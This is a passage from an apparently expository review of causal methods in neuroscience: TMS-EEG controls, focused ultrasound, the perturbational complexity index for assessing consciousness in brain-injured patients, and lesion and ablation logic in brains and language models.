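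Some experiments have found a second, earlier window at delays of about 20 to 40 milliseconds. Researchers have interpreted the earlier window as the first pass of signals through V1, and the later one as feedback from higher areas. According to Kammer's review, the later window is robust but the earlier one is unreliable, because it appeared in only some people and the same laboratory sometimes failed to replicate it. The letter experiment is therefore good evidence that the visual cortex is involved at around 100 milliseconds, but weak evidence for the two-stage theory.

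The word "lesion" is also misleading, because a pulse adds activity before it suppresses any. The initial burst of firing in one region could disrupt a task by disturbing the regions that receive its signals, even if the task does not normally need the region under the coil. So a virtual lesion is weaker evidence that a task needs a region than silencing the region with a drug.

### Effects away from the coil

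Area V5 is the human counterpart of MT, the motion area from the monkey experiments. In *Cerebral visual motion blindness* (1992), pulses over a patch of cortex about 1 centimetre wide, in the position of V5, briefly abolished the perception of motion. In a later experiment, Hotson and colleagues gave pulses over the left side, and people became worse at judging motion in both halves of the visual field. Recordings from single neurons had led the researchers to expect a deficit mainly on the right. The V5 areas in the two hemispheres are directly connected, so part of the deficit may have arisen in the right hemisphere, which was not the one under the coil. The effect of the pulses may therefore be less localised than the 1992 result suggests.

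In one set of visual searches, disrupting V5 even improved people's performance when the target had nothing to do with motion. A plausible explanation is that visual areas inhibit one another, so disrupting V5 reduces its inhibition of the others. In that case, the improvement depends on the other areas, although the pulse was over V5.

Scans confirm that the activity spreads. Positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow with a radioactive tracer, showed that pulses over an area that controls eye movements raised blood flow in several other areas of the same hemisphere and some in the opposite one. *A novel concurrent TMS‐fMRI method to reveal propagation patterns* used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, to compare strong and weak prefrontal pulses. The strong pulses were at 115% of the motor threshold and the weak ones at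 60%. This threshold is the lowest intensity that reliably makes a muscle respond when the coil is over the motor cortex. Activity spread to parietal and temporal areas, mostly in the same hemisphere, but the pattern differed considerably from person to person. Weak pulses are only a partial control because the coil also clicks more quietly.

Blood flow changes too slowly to show the order in which regions respond. Implanted electrodes are fast enough and more precise than EEG, but few experiments have combined them with magnetic pulses. Tsang, Tatz and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation with intracranial recording in humans and primates*, found seven studies in non-human primates and six in people. Neurons near the coil fired as early as 2 milliseconds after a pulse, and regions beyond the stimulated area responded too. *Dose-dependent power and connectivity modulation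 of low frequency oscillations* reports that stronger prefrontal pulses in monkeys caused larger changes in low-frequency activity, both nearby and as far away as the temporal lobe. The experiment included sham pulses, which makes it unlikely that the sound of the coil alone caused the changes.

The activity can travel indirectly from one cortical area to another. Ziemann and colleagues describe a study that combined EEG, implanted electrodes in people and rodents, and a computer model, and attributed much of the EEG response about 200 milliseconds after a premotor pulse to a rebound of activity in the thalamus. An arrow drawn between two cortical areas on the basis of such a response would leave out the thalamus, an important part of the route.

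### Angle, strength and the state of the brain

Turning the coil over the same spot can change the response. The coil's electric field acts most strongly on nerve fibres that run along it, particularly where they bend or end, so each angle excites a different mixture of fibres. One group stimulated part of the premotor cortex in 36 directions and found that the EEG responses about 20 and 40 milliseconds after the pulse depended strongly on direction. Two laboratories that both report stimulating "premotor cortex" may therefore have disturbed different sets of neurons.

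Only some peaks in the EEG grow in proportion to the strength of the pulse, and the relation between pulse strength and peak size differs between brain regions. Over the motor cortex, a pulse above the threshold makes a muscle twitch, which sends sensory signals back to the brain. Some researchers attribute an EEG peak at around 60 milliseconds to this feedback.

The state of the brain matters just as much. When a person is awake, a pulse typically sets off a rapid series of waves that involve distant regions. In deep sleep, the same stimulation produces a first wave that is nearly twice as high and arrives later, followed by one large slow wave that peaks at about 150 milliseconds. The wave may stay near the coil or spread widely, depending on the site, but the rapid sequence is gone. The anatomical connections have not changed in the few minutes it takes to fall asleep. Ziemann and colleagues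 suggest that cortical neurons in sleep fall silent after their first burst, which breaks the chain of influence. (The perturbational complexity index is an attempt to measure this difference.)

Smaller changes of state also affect the response. The early response grows the longer a person has been awake and varies with attention and the time of day. Researchers usually average the EEG over a hundred or more pulses to separate the response from ongoing activity, so the published curve may blend several different responses.

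### The click and the tap

The brain also responds to the coil's click and to the tap felt when the electric field excites nerves and muscles in the scalp. The typical EEG response is a negative wave about 100 milliseconds after the pulse (the N100) and a positive wave at about 200 milliseconds (the P200), strongest over the front and middle of the head. Other sudden sounds and touches evoke much the same waves. Because these waves follow every pulse at the same delay, averaging preserves them along with the cortex's direct response.

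Researchers had long known about the coil's click and masked it with noise played through earphones. In 2019 Conde and colleagues reported, in *The non-transcranial TMS-evoked potential is an inherent source of ambiguity*, that such precautions had not been enough. They stimulated prefrontal and parietal cortex, using masking noise and a layer of foam under the coil, and compared the responses with those to a realistic sham that reproduced the sensations. The real and sham responses were closely similar in timing and distribution over the scalp, in both their early and late parts. If this were generally true, many maps of activity spreading from the stimulated area would largely show how the brain responds to noises and taps.

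Defenders of the method agreed that contamination was a risk, but replied that the responses in this experiment, both real and sham, differed substantially from those in many earlier studies. One possible reason is that the real pulses barely excited the cortex, leaving little except the sensory response. Pulses outside the motor cortex cause no twitch to confirm that they worked, so many laboratories now watch the early EEG response live and adjust the coil until the response is clear.

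*Characterising the contribution of auditory and somatosensory inputs to TMS-evoked potentials* (Biabani, Fornito and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful evidence on which parts of the response to trust. The researchers stimulated prefrontal, premotor and parietal cortex in three experiments with 135 people in total. As controls, they used pulses to the shoulder and, in one experiment, a weak electric shock to the scalp with a click. The late waves, N100 and P200, looked much the same wherever the coil was, including on the shoulder. Responses within the first 60 milliseconds differed between sites and were largest near the stimulated region. When the researchers turned off the masking noise for 12 people, the late waves grew but the early responses did not change.

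Twitching scalp muscles distorted the early response in some people. Still, these results reconcile much of the dispute. A strong early response that depends on the stimulation site is probably cortical, while a late wave over the middle of the head is probably sensory unless a good control shows otherwise.

Reproducibility is a poor guide to whether a scalp response reflects the direct effect of TMS on the cortex. Song and colleagues found that the scalp pattern from 90 milliseconds onwards was very similar from one session to the next for both real and sham pulses, with agreement above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After they removed the sensory response, agreement for one parietal site fell to between 0.4 and 0.67. A sham-controlled experiment with the sedative diazepam indicated that drug effects on late waves were largely changes in the response to sound and touch. Researchers had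 earlier interpreted these effects as changes in the cortex's response to TMS.

### Do the two responses add?

The obvious remedy is to subtract the sham response from the real one. Let T be the direct response of the cortex, P the sensory response to the real pulse and P′ the sensory response to the sham. If the direct and sensory responses influence each other, there is also an interaction, I. Then

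real − sham = T + (P − P′) + I

The subtraction gives T only if the sham matches the real sensation and there is no interaction. *Evoked EEG Responses to TMS Targeting Regions Outside the Primary Motor Cortex* explains that the second condition might fail because strong stimulation of the skin could change the person's attention or the excitability of the cortex.

Gordon, Metsomaa and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the effects of TMS-related somatosensory inputs on TMS-evoked potentials*, tested this by varying the sensation and checking whether the difference stayed the same. They gave 20 people pulses over the motor cortex and the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. In two conditions, they added strong scalp shocks to both real and sham pulses, at three or six times the weakest shock the person could feel. In the other two, they added shocks to the scalp or shoulder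 only with the sham pulses, and adjusted the shocks until the late sensory waves matched those from a real pulse.

They detected no differences between the conditions in the first 110 milliseconds. Since a small study can easily miss a difference, they also tested whether any differences were smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. For responses over the stimulated regions, the test supported this at about 30, 50 and 110 milliseconds for the motor cortex, and at about 30 and 55 milliseconds for the supplementary motor area. The shocks obscured the first 20 milliseconds, so the experiment provides no evidence about that period. It also varied only touch, and every condition included masking noise and clicks.

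Some later differences probably came from shams that didn't match. But mismatched shams couldn't easily explain one difference, about 250 milliseconds after pulses to the supplementary motor area. Gordon and colleagues suspect that the pulse changed how the brain processed the shocks, which would be a true interaction.

Three months later, a review by Ziemann and colleagues called the assumption that simple subtraction works "most likely incorrect". The four researchers who ran the experiment also co-wrote the review, and the two papers conflict less than they seem to. The review's main reason is that the late sensory waves shrink when people can predict the pulse, so P and P′ may differ, whereas the experiment mostly provides evidence against a large I in the early response. Subtraction currently looks reasonable for roughly the first tenth of a second and doubtful afterwards.

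### Reaching deeper with ultrasound

TMS cannot stimulate a small structure deep in the brain without affecting the cortex above it more strongly. Focused ultrasound may be able to. Many small sources send pressure waves through the skull, timed so that they add up at one point. The smallest possible focus is about one wavelength across, and the wavelength is the speed of sound divided by the frequency. At 1,500 metres per second and 500 kilohertz, that is 3 millimetres. Higher frequencies would give a smaller focus, but the skull absorbs more of the sound at those frequencies.

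Martin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a helmet with 256 ultrasound sources and a focus of about 3 cubic millimetres (*Ultrasound system for precise neuromodulation of human deep brain circuits*). They aimed it at the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to V1, while seven people watched a flashing checkerboard in a scanner. Ultrasound increased the response of the visual cortex on the same side. In three of the volunteers, they also targeted another part of the thalamus, about 23 millimetres away, and found no such effect.

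In a further experiment with four people, 80 seconds of rhythmic ultrasound lowered the visual cortex's response about 40 minutes later. In these experiments, researchers inferred from the cortex's response that the ultrasound had reached its target. Kop, Mohammadjavadi and colleagues (2026) have since found increased responses in both the nucleus and V1 in a double-blind experiment with 24 adults, reported in *Dose-dependent ultrasound neuromodulation of the human brain*. The increase in V1 occurred in the part of the map connected to the stimulated spot. The effect was larger in people whose tissue the ultrasound displaced further, but the simulated ultrasound intensity did not predict the effect.

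This is good evidence of directed influence from a deep structure to the cortex. How ultrasound affects neurons is less clear. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes several competing mechanisms and concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which settings will excite neurons and which will inhibit them. Two members of the team plan to use the method to study conscious vision. One of them, the philosopher Matthias Michel, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in January 2026 that "we don't really know to what extent it's going to work".

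### Involvement, influence and content

With good controls, TMS can show that a region, or something closely connected to it, is involved in a task during a particular fraction of a second. It can also show that one region influences another, as long as a matching sham does not produce the same response. In a few cases a pulse is enough to cause an effect, such as moving a thumb when applied over the motor cortex.

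None of this shows what a region's activity represents. The letter experiment would have come out the same if the visual cortex represented letters, edges or only contrast. Kammer thinks the pulse probably also disrupts the fibres that carry signals to V1, and blocking those would also erase the letters. The movable gap comes closest to a finding about content, because it links a patch of cortex to a place in the visual field, but it does not show what the patch contributes to seeing that place. To test whether a pattern of activity stands for the letter A, a researcher would want to replace it with the pattern for B and see whether the person then sees a B. A magnetic field that covers several square centimetres is far too coarse to do this.

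## The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) condenses the EEG response to a TMS pulse into one number, near 0 for a simple response and near 1 for a highly complex one. It is mainly meant to help doctors assess people who open their eyes after a severe brain injury but do not respond to anyone. In the standard bedside examination, doctors look for behaviour that goes beyond reflexes. A conscious patient who is deaf, paralysed or unable to understand speech may fail it, but measuring PCI does not require the patient to hear, move or cooperate.

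*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) starts from the premise that every experience has many specific features that set it apart from others, yet forms a whole that does not divide into independent parts. Casali and colleagues reasoned that a brain capable of such experience needs areas that do different things and also influence one another. A pulse can test for both at once. If the areas have little influence on one another, the response should stay near the coil. If they influence one another but all react alike, the response should spread but look much the same everywhere. Only a brain with both properties should produce a widespread and varied response.

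Recordings from one volunteer illustrate all three outcomes. During wakefulness, a pulse of 90 volts per metre activated a series of areas at different times, and PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response, and PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse of 160 volts per metre during deep sleep activated much of the cortex for a few hundred milliseconds, but the areas all responded in roughly the same way and PCI was 0.23. A measure of how far activity spreads would not have distinguished this last response from the waking one.

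### A theory the index can do without

The reasoning comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a co-author of the 2013 paper, had been developing for years. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it generates information as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. Gamez (2014), in *Are Information Or Data Patterns Correlated With Consciousness*, quotes a passage in which Tononi extends the theory to any mechanism that integrates information, whether it is made of neurons or silicon chips and whether or not it can report anything.

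PCI requires much less than this. The measures that theorists had proposed worked only for simple simulated systems or under very restrictive assumptions, and no one had tested them on human brains. Casali and colleagues instead measured how compressible an EEG response was, and tested this measure on people whose state they knew. Even if the theory were false, people would still have higher PCI values awake than in deep sleep, and doctors could still use the difference. The success of PCI is only modest evidence for the theory, because any theory on which consciousness depends on distant brain areas exchanging signals would also predict a richer response in people who are awake.

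### From EEG traces to one number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Average the EEG over roughly 200 pulses.
2. Estimate which currents in the cortex produced the voltages on the scalp. Many patterns of current would produce the same voltages, so the estimate depends on a model of the head and on a rule for choosing among the patterns.
3. Test whether the current at each cortical source is significantly stronger than chance at each moment. Write 1 if it is and 0 if not. This gives a matrix with thousands of rows, one for each source, and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds.
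4. Compress the matrix with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the method behind ZIP files, and count the pieces.
5. Divide by the number of pieces to expect from a random matrix of the same size with the same share of ones.

The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it as soon as the current piece is one that has not occurred before. The string 0101010101 splits into 0, 1 and 01010101. The last piece runs to the end because it only repeats what came earlier. The string 0100011110 is equally long but splits into 0, 1, 00, 011 and 110, because it is less repetitive. The number of pieces is the Lempel-Ziv complexity, c.

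If the matrix has L entries and p is the share of ones, then

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the source entropy, which is 1 when ones and zeros are equally common and falls towards 0 as either becomes rare. A long random string has about L × H / log₂L pieces, so its PCI is about 1.

Consider a toy matrix of 32 sources and 32 moments. It has 1,024 entries, and log₂L is 10. Reading it one source after another gives these results:

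| Response | Share of ones | H | Pieces | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local: the first four sources are active for the first 8 moments | 3% | 0.20 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Uniform: all sources are active for the first 16 moments | 50% | 1.00 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Varied: the first source is active for 1 moment, the next for 2, and so on up to 32 | 52% | 1.00 | 34 | 0.33 |
| Random: a coin toss decides every entry | about 50% | 1.00 | about 100 | about 1 |

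The varied response involves about as much activity as the uniform one, but takes more than eight times as many pieces to describe. (These values aren't comparable with those of real brains, because a real matrix is far larger.)

The local response scores higher than the uniform one mainly because dividing by a small H inflates its score. With even fewer ones, the score could become meaningless. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, therefore set PCI to 0 whenever H was 0.08 or less, which corresponds to about 1% ones. That few ones could easily be false alarms from the statistical test.

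The coin tosses have the highest score of all, although they contain no response. This is why the earlier steps matter so much. Random activity rarely survives the averaging and the statistical test, because it does not recur at the same delay after each pulse. (The brain's reaction to the coil's click does recur, so experimenters need masking noise here too.)

### Finding a cutoff

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 208 recordings from 52 people:

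| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Healthy, under midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Healthy, under propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Healthy, under xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Brain injury, reflexes only | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Brain injury, minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Brain injury, communication recovered | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
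| Locked-in (conscious, communicating only with the eyes) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The 32 volunteers whom the team recorded awake included those recorded asleep or under anaesthesia. Sleep and the three drugs work in different ways, so the low values are unlikely to be a side effect of one drug. Among healthy people, neither the stimulated area nor the strength of the pulse detectably affected PCI. PCI also changed by degrees. Six people under light propofol sedation, who still reacted to a loud voice or a gentle shake, had values from 0.34 to 0.42. One volunteer had a value of 0.46 during rapid-eye-movement sleep and reported a dream on waking.

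That last result matters because it distinguishes consciousness from responsiveness. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) examined this distinction in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, using a benchmark group of 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could confirm whether they had been conscious. Some had been dreaming or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive but with vivid experiences that they describe afterwards. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions, including ketamine and dreaming, from the unconscious ones without error.

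The researchers chose the cutoff to fit the same recordings it separates perfectly, so a fairer test is whether it also works in people whose recordings were not used to set it.

### Patients who cannot report

Minimally conscious patients provide a test of the index. They cannot communicate reliably, but they sometimes follow an object with their eyes or obey a simple command, which doctors take as evidence of consciousness. Casarotto and colleagues found values above the cutoff in 36 of 38 such patients, a sensitivity of 94.7%.

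They also examined 43 patients who showed only reflexes, a condition called a vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. In 13, the pulse produced no significant response, so PCI was 0. In 21, it produced a simple response like those in sleep and anaesthesia. The remaining nine had values above the cutoff, in the same range as conscious people. Researchers later learned the outcome for eight of these nine, and six had become minimally conscious.

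Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow with 24 patients, using the same cutoff. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients exceeded it, and the twelfth had a value of 0.27. One patient who had regained communication also exceeded it. Of 11 unresponsive patients, seven had low values and four had high ones, between 0.45 and 0.56. The bedside scores of these four were no better than those of the other seven, so PCI separated patients whom the examination did not. The researchers could follow three of the high-PCI patients, of whom one became minimally conscious and two did not improve. These outcomes were less encouraging than those in the earlier study, but the numbers are too small to establish that the two studies differ.

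The replication supports the method in a new hospital, but it was only partly independent. The Moscow team used the same model of equipment, and Silvia Casarotto, who led the 2016 study, was one of the two people who analysed the recordings. Neither analyst knew the patients' diagnoses.

Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, linked the loss of complexity in unresponsive patients to a tendency of cortical neurons to fall silent after an input, much as they do in deep sleep. Low PCI in these patients therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the connections between areas are gone. The silent neurons are still alive, so a treatment could conceivably restore complexity. PCI can also rise before other signs change. In a patient whom Napolitani describes, it increased between days 15 and 33 after the injury, while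 the bedside scores and the resting EEG hardly changed.

Most of these patients were weeks, months or years past their injury, but families often have to decide about life support within days. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of TMS and EEG on one patient in the acute stage whose other assessments, including brain scans, had suggested a vegetative state. It concludes that the method may detect signs of consciousness that current advanced tests miss. One case can show that the measurement is feasible in intensive care, but not how often it is right. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, a study of 120 participants that began in November 2024, should provide better evidence. Sedation will be one difficulty, because intensive-care patients often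 receive propofol or midazolam, and both drugs lower PCI in healthy people.

### A faster version

Estimating cortical sources is slow and requires a dense net of electrodes. A later version of the index, PCIst ("st" for state transitions), avoids this step by working directly on the voltages at the scalp.

PCIst first reduces the averaged EEG to a few principal components, which are independent waveforms that together account for most of the response. For each component, the algorithm counts how often the signal moves between different levels after the pulse and subtracts a weighted count from before the pulse. It makes these counts at many thresholds and keeps the one at which the difference is largest. The index is the sum over all components, or equivalently

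PCIst = number of components × average number of extra transitions per component

A response that is the same everywhere has few components, and one that rises and falls only once has few transitions. In its developers' test recordings, awake people had an average of 7.2 components and 6.7 extra transitions per component, for a PCIst of about 48. In sleep and anaesthesia, the averages were 4.0 and 3.5, for a PCIst of about 14. PCIst separated the two groups as well as PCI did, and it took less than a second to compute, while PCI took several minutes. It also worked almost as well with the 19 electrodes of an ordinary clinical EEG, and its developers applied it to recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

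PCIst values can exceed 1, and they depend on the recording. With fewer pulses, for example, values in awake people fall because more of the response is lost in noise. Comparing values from different laboratories is therefore risky.

In *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026) compared 28 people with Alzheimer's disease to 27 healthy people. The average PCIst was 20.1 in the patients and 28.2 in the controls. They suggest that the difference may reflect the decline of conscious processes such as attention and working memory.

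But the healthy controls, who were awake, also scored far below the earlier average of 48. Age, equipment and data processing could all contribute to that gap, so it is risky to apply one laboratory's scale to another's patients. The result also shows that a lower value need not mean less consciousness. People with early Alzheimer's disease are plainly conscious, and their PCIst may fall because the disease has damaged the cortex and its connections. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* recommends establishing normal ranges for different ages and causes of injury, which would help with both problems.

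### What the pulse adds

TMS equipment is expensive and awkward to use at a bedside, so researchers would prefer to get the same information from an ordinary EEG. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, tested whether they could. They started with a computer model of 84 connected brain regions and varied the strength of the connections. When the connections were weak, the regions acted almost independently. When they were strong, the regions settled into a stable pattern. In between, simulated pulses increased the complexity of activity most, by up to five times, and spontaneous activity kept switching between patterns. The model therefore suggests that the two kinds of measurement reflect the same underlying condition. (It measured complexity over ten seconds, though, while PCI covers less than a third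 of a second.)

The team then analysed existing recordings from 15 healthy people, each awake and under xenon, propofol or ketamine anaesthesia (five people per drug). The most successful measure was "fluidity". To calculate it, the researchers divided the EEG into short windows and noted which electrodes' signals rose and fell together in each. They compared these patterns across windows and measured how much the similarity varied. Like PCI, fluidity perfectly separated the recordings in which people reported experiences from those in which they did not.

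Another measure counted the different groups of electrodes that became unusually active together. All 15 people, including those on ketamine, had a higher count awake than under anaesthesia. PCI puts ketamine and wakefulness on the same side of its cutoff, so here the ordinary EEG showed a difference that the response to the pulse did not.

These results give little reason to use a pulse to detect loss of consciousness in healthy people, but brain injury is a harder test. Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index*, compared the two approaches in 39 minimally conscious patients. All had PCI values above the cutoff. But in some, the ordinary EEG had strong slow waves and very little of the 8 to 13 Hz rhythm typical of relaxed wakefulness, a pattern more common in unresponsive patients.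 These patients might have seemed unconscious if judged by their EEG rhythms alone.

The pulse did better in that comparison, but most of the patients had already taken part in the 2016 study, so they provide little independent support for the cutoff. The comparison also included only the strength of slow and fast rhythms, which are much simpler measures than fluidity. Fluidity might have done better, and testing it in the same patients would better show how much the pulse adds to diagnosis.

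The pulse has a clearer advantage for understanding how the brain works, because an ordinary EEG cannot easily distinguish areas that influence one another from areas that share an input. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* adds that similar patterns of activity can occur with and without consciousness. A pulse pushes the brain out of its current state and tests how it can respond, which its spontaneous activity may not reveal.

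### What a high value supports

A high PCI is good evidence that the cortex can produce widespread and varied interactions. Inferring that an unresponsive patient with a high value is conscious also requires an analogy with people who can report their experiences. In all the benchmark recordings, high values occurred only in people who were conscious, so Sinitsyn and colleagues consider it the simplest assumption that unresponsive patients with high values also have a capacity for consciousness. However, a brain with that capacity might not be having any experience at that moment, and a brain might keep this kind of complexity after losing something else that experience requires.

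Even the benchmark depends on memory, because researchers classified sleeping and anaesthetised people as unconscious if they reported no experiences on waking. People can forget experiences, and midazolam in particular impairs memory. If some of the people classified as unconscious did have experiences, then a low PCI is compatible with consciousness.

The error rate is also less certain than "100%" suggests. None of the 24 healthy people whom Casali and colleagues recorded in sleep or anaesthesia had a value above 0.31. But even if the true error rate were 12%, a sample of 24 would show no errors about one time in twenty. At that rate, around five of the 43 unresponsive patients in the 2016 study would have exceeded the cutoff by mistake. Nine exceeded it, so errors could account for some of them, though probably not all. The true rate in patients could be higher still, because injured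 brains may differ from sleeping ones.

Later recovery makes it more likely that a high PCI value meant something, but it does not show that the patient was conscious during the test, because the brain may have regained the necessary connections before consciousness returned. More direct evidence comes from asking patients to do something and looking for the response in their brain activity. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024) reports that 25% of 241 patients with no visible response to commands responded to them on EEG or functional MRI. A patient who repeatedly follows an instruction has almost certainly understood it. But many conscious patients could fail the task because it requires hearing, language and sustained attention, none of which PCI requires.

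A low value is harder to interpret than a high one because a pulse over damaged tissue may produce no response even if the rest of the cortex works well. Researchers therefore stimulate several sites and keep the highest value. In Moscow, injuries and fatigue limited half of the patients to a single site, including the one minimally conscious patient whose value fell below the cutoff. Testing more sites makes doctors less likely to overlook a responsive area, but it also makes a high value more likely to occur by chance.

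The pulse causes the brain's response, but the link between PCI and consciousness is only a correlation. No one has raised or lowered complexity alone to see whether consciousness changes. Sleep and anaesthetics also alter much else in the brain, including its chemistry and its response to sensory input. PCI could track consciousness well even if complexity were only a by-product of whatever makes a person conscious.

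Researchers also cannot infer a particular circuit from the index. In the toy matrix, swapping the labels of a frontal and a parietal source would leave the score unchanged, because the string of ones and zeros would be the same. Different injuries can also lower PCI by the same amount, one by cutting the connections between areas and another by making neurons fall silent too soon. The index therefore supports a claim about global organisation. To find out which areas took part, researchers have to go back to the matrix they used to calculate it.

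## Removing parts: brain lesions and network ablation

Doctors studied patients with brain damage long before researchers could silence a patch of cortex with a drug or a magnetic pulse. In 1861 Paul Broca described a man with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The man understood much of what he heard but could say little more than one syllable, and an autopsy showed damage to his left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood little.

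Computer scientists now remove parts of language models, a procedure called ablation, for much the same reason that doctors studied these patients. If a behaviour breaks down when a part is removed, it presumably depended on that part. How much more we can learn from the breakdown depends on what else the removal disturbs and how the remaining parts respond.

### Single and double dissociation

When damage impairs one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. This is weak evidence that the damaged tissue is specialised for the impaired task, because that task may be harder. A patient who can repeat "cat" but not a twelve-word sentence may have lost some of an ability that both tasks require, and have enough left only for the easier one.

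In a double dissociation, damage at one site impairs one task but spares another, and damage at a second site does the reverse. The tasks might be speaking and comprehension, roughly as in Broca's and Wernicke's patients. Difficulty alone cannot explain both cases, because speaking would have to be harder than comprehension for one patient and easier for the other. Many neuropsychologists went further and concluded that the two tasks rely on separate modules.

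A double dissociation does not prove that two tasks depend on separate parts. Suppose speaking gets 70% of its support from part A and 30% from part B, while comprehension gets 30% from A and 70% from B. Count any score below 50% as a failure. Without A, the system fails at speaking and passes at comprehension, and without B it does the reverse. A clinician would see a perfect double dissociation, although both parts contribute to both tasks.

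In 1994 the neuropsychologist Martha Farah criticised the related assumption that after damage to one part, the others go on working as before. She called this assumption locality. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) credits David Plaut and Tim Shallice with showing in 1993 that graded damage can produce crossed deficits without separate modules. Their small artificial network read words by way of their meanings. Direct connections led from letters to meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units pulled an approximate meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the clean-up units helped them more. Damage to the direct connections therefore impaired the reading of abstract words most, and severe damage to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words most,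 even though no part of the network dealt with only one kind of word.

Plaut examined the same network more closely in 1995 and found that lesions of equal size could have different effects, depending on which connections they happened to remove. A theory based on only one or two patients may therefore be unreliable. A double dissociation is still good evidence that two tasks depend on the damaged parts in different ways.

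### What to put in the gap

When an experimenter removes a component from an artificial network, the later layers still need a number in place of its output, so every ablation is a replacement. Let M(x) be the model's normal output on input x, and M(x, a) its output when the experimenter sets the component's activation to a. The measured effect is the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)), where L measures the difference between the two outputs.

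Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half. The model adds this number to other terms, and L is the squared difference.

| Method | Replacement a | Average effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 101 |
| Mean ablation | The average of A(x′) over many inputs x′ | 1 |
| Resample ablation | A(x′) for an input x′ drawn at random | 2 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that makes the average effect smallest | 1 |

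The component looks vital under zero ablation and minor under mean ablation, and both results are correct. The rest of the model may depend heavily on receiving a value of about 10, as a radio depends on its power supply. But the component's output is always either 9 or 11, so it provides little information about the input.

The best constant can differ from the mean. Suppose a component outputs 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest, and L is the absolute error. The mean is 1, a value the component never produces, and using it gives an average error of 1.8. Using zero gives an average error of 1, so zero ablation is also optimal ablation here.

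Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the current input, and the effect of this deletion is what the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a resampled activation might carry a name from another sentence. All four methods in the table delete the same information, because none of the replacements depends on the current input. Any harm beyond what the optimal constant causes must therefore come from spoofing.

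They measured how much this matters using GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is a standard test case. For the median component, optimal ablation had only 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. So most of the effect that the usual methods measured on this task was harm done by the replacement.

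Optimal ablation can also miss a component that the model needs. If a component outputs exactly 10 on every input, the optimal constant is also 10, so the measured effect is zero even if the model would fail were the component removed. The right method depends on whether the researcher wants to know what information about the input a component contributes or whether the model can run without it.

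Neuroscientists have fewer kinds of ablation to choose from. A lesion, or a drug that silences cells, amounts to zero ablation, and no one can hold a brain region at its average activity instead. If an animal fails at a task after a region is silenced, that region may have supplied information for the task, or only a steady input that other regions need to work.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not sudden silence

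Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, separated these possibilities by comparing sudden silencing with permanent loss. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise movement. The same laboratory had previously found that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers injected the silencing drug muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance dropped and the paw movements became erratic, even though the drug reached a much smaller volume of tissue than the lesions had destroyed.

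One rat went through both procedures. The lowest dose of the drug disrupted its skill, yet the rat performed normally ten days after the researchers destroyed the same area. In five other rats, the team made neurons in motor cortex sensitive to light, then used light to stimulate them. The stimulation was too weak to move a resting animal, but it disrupted the skill.

The second half of the work, on zebra finches, makes the cause clearer. A male finch learns a courtship song, and a brain area called HVC controls its timing. HVC receives excitatory signals from another area, Nif. Five birds that had lost Nif on both sides sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif. They sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without an HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif,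 nearer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

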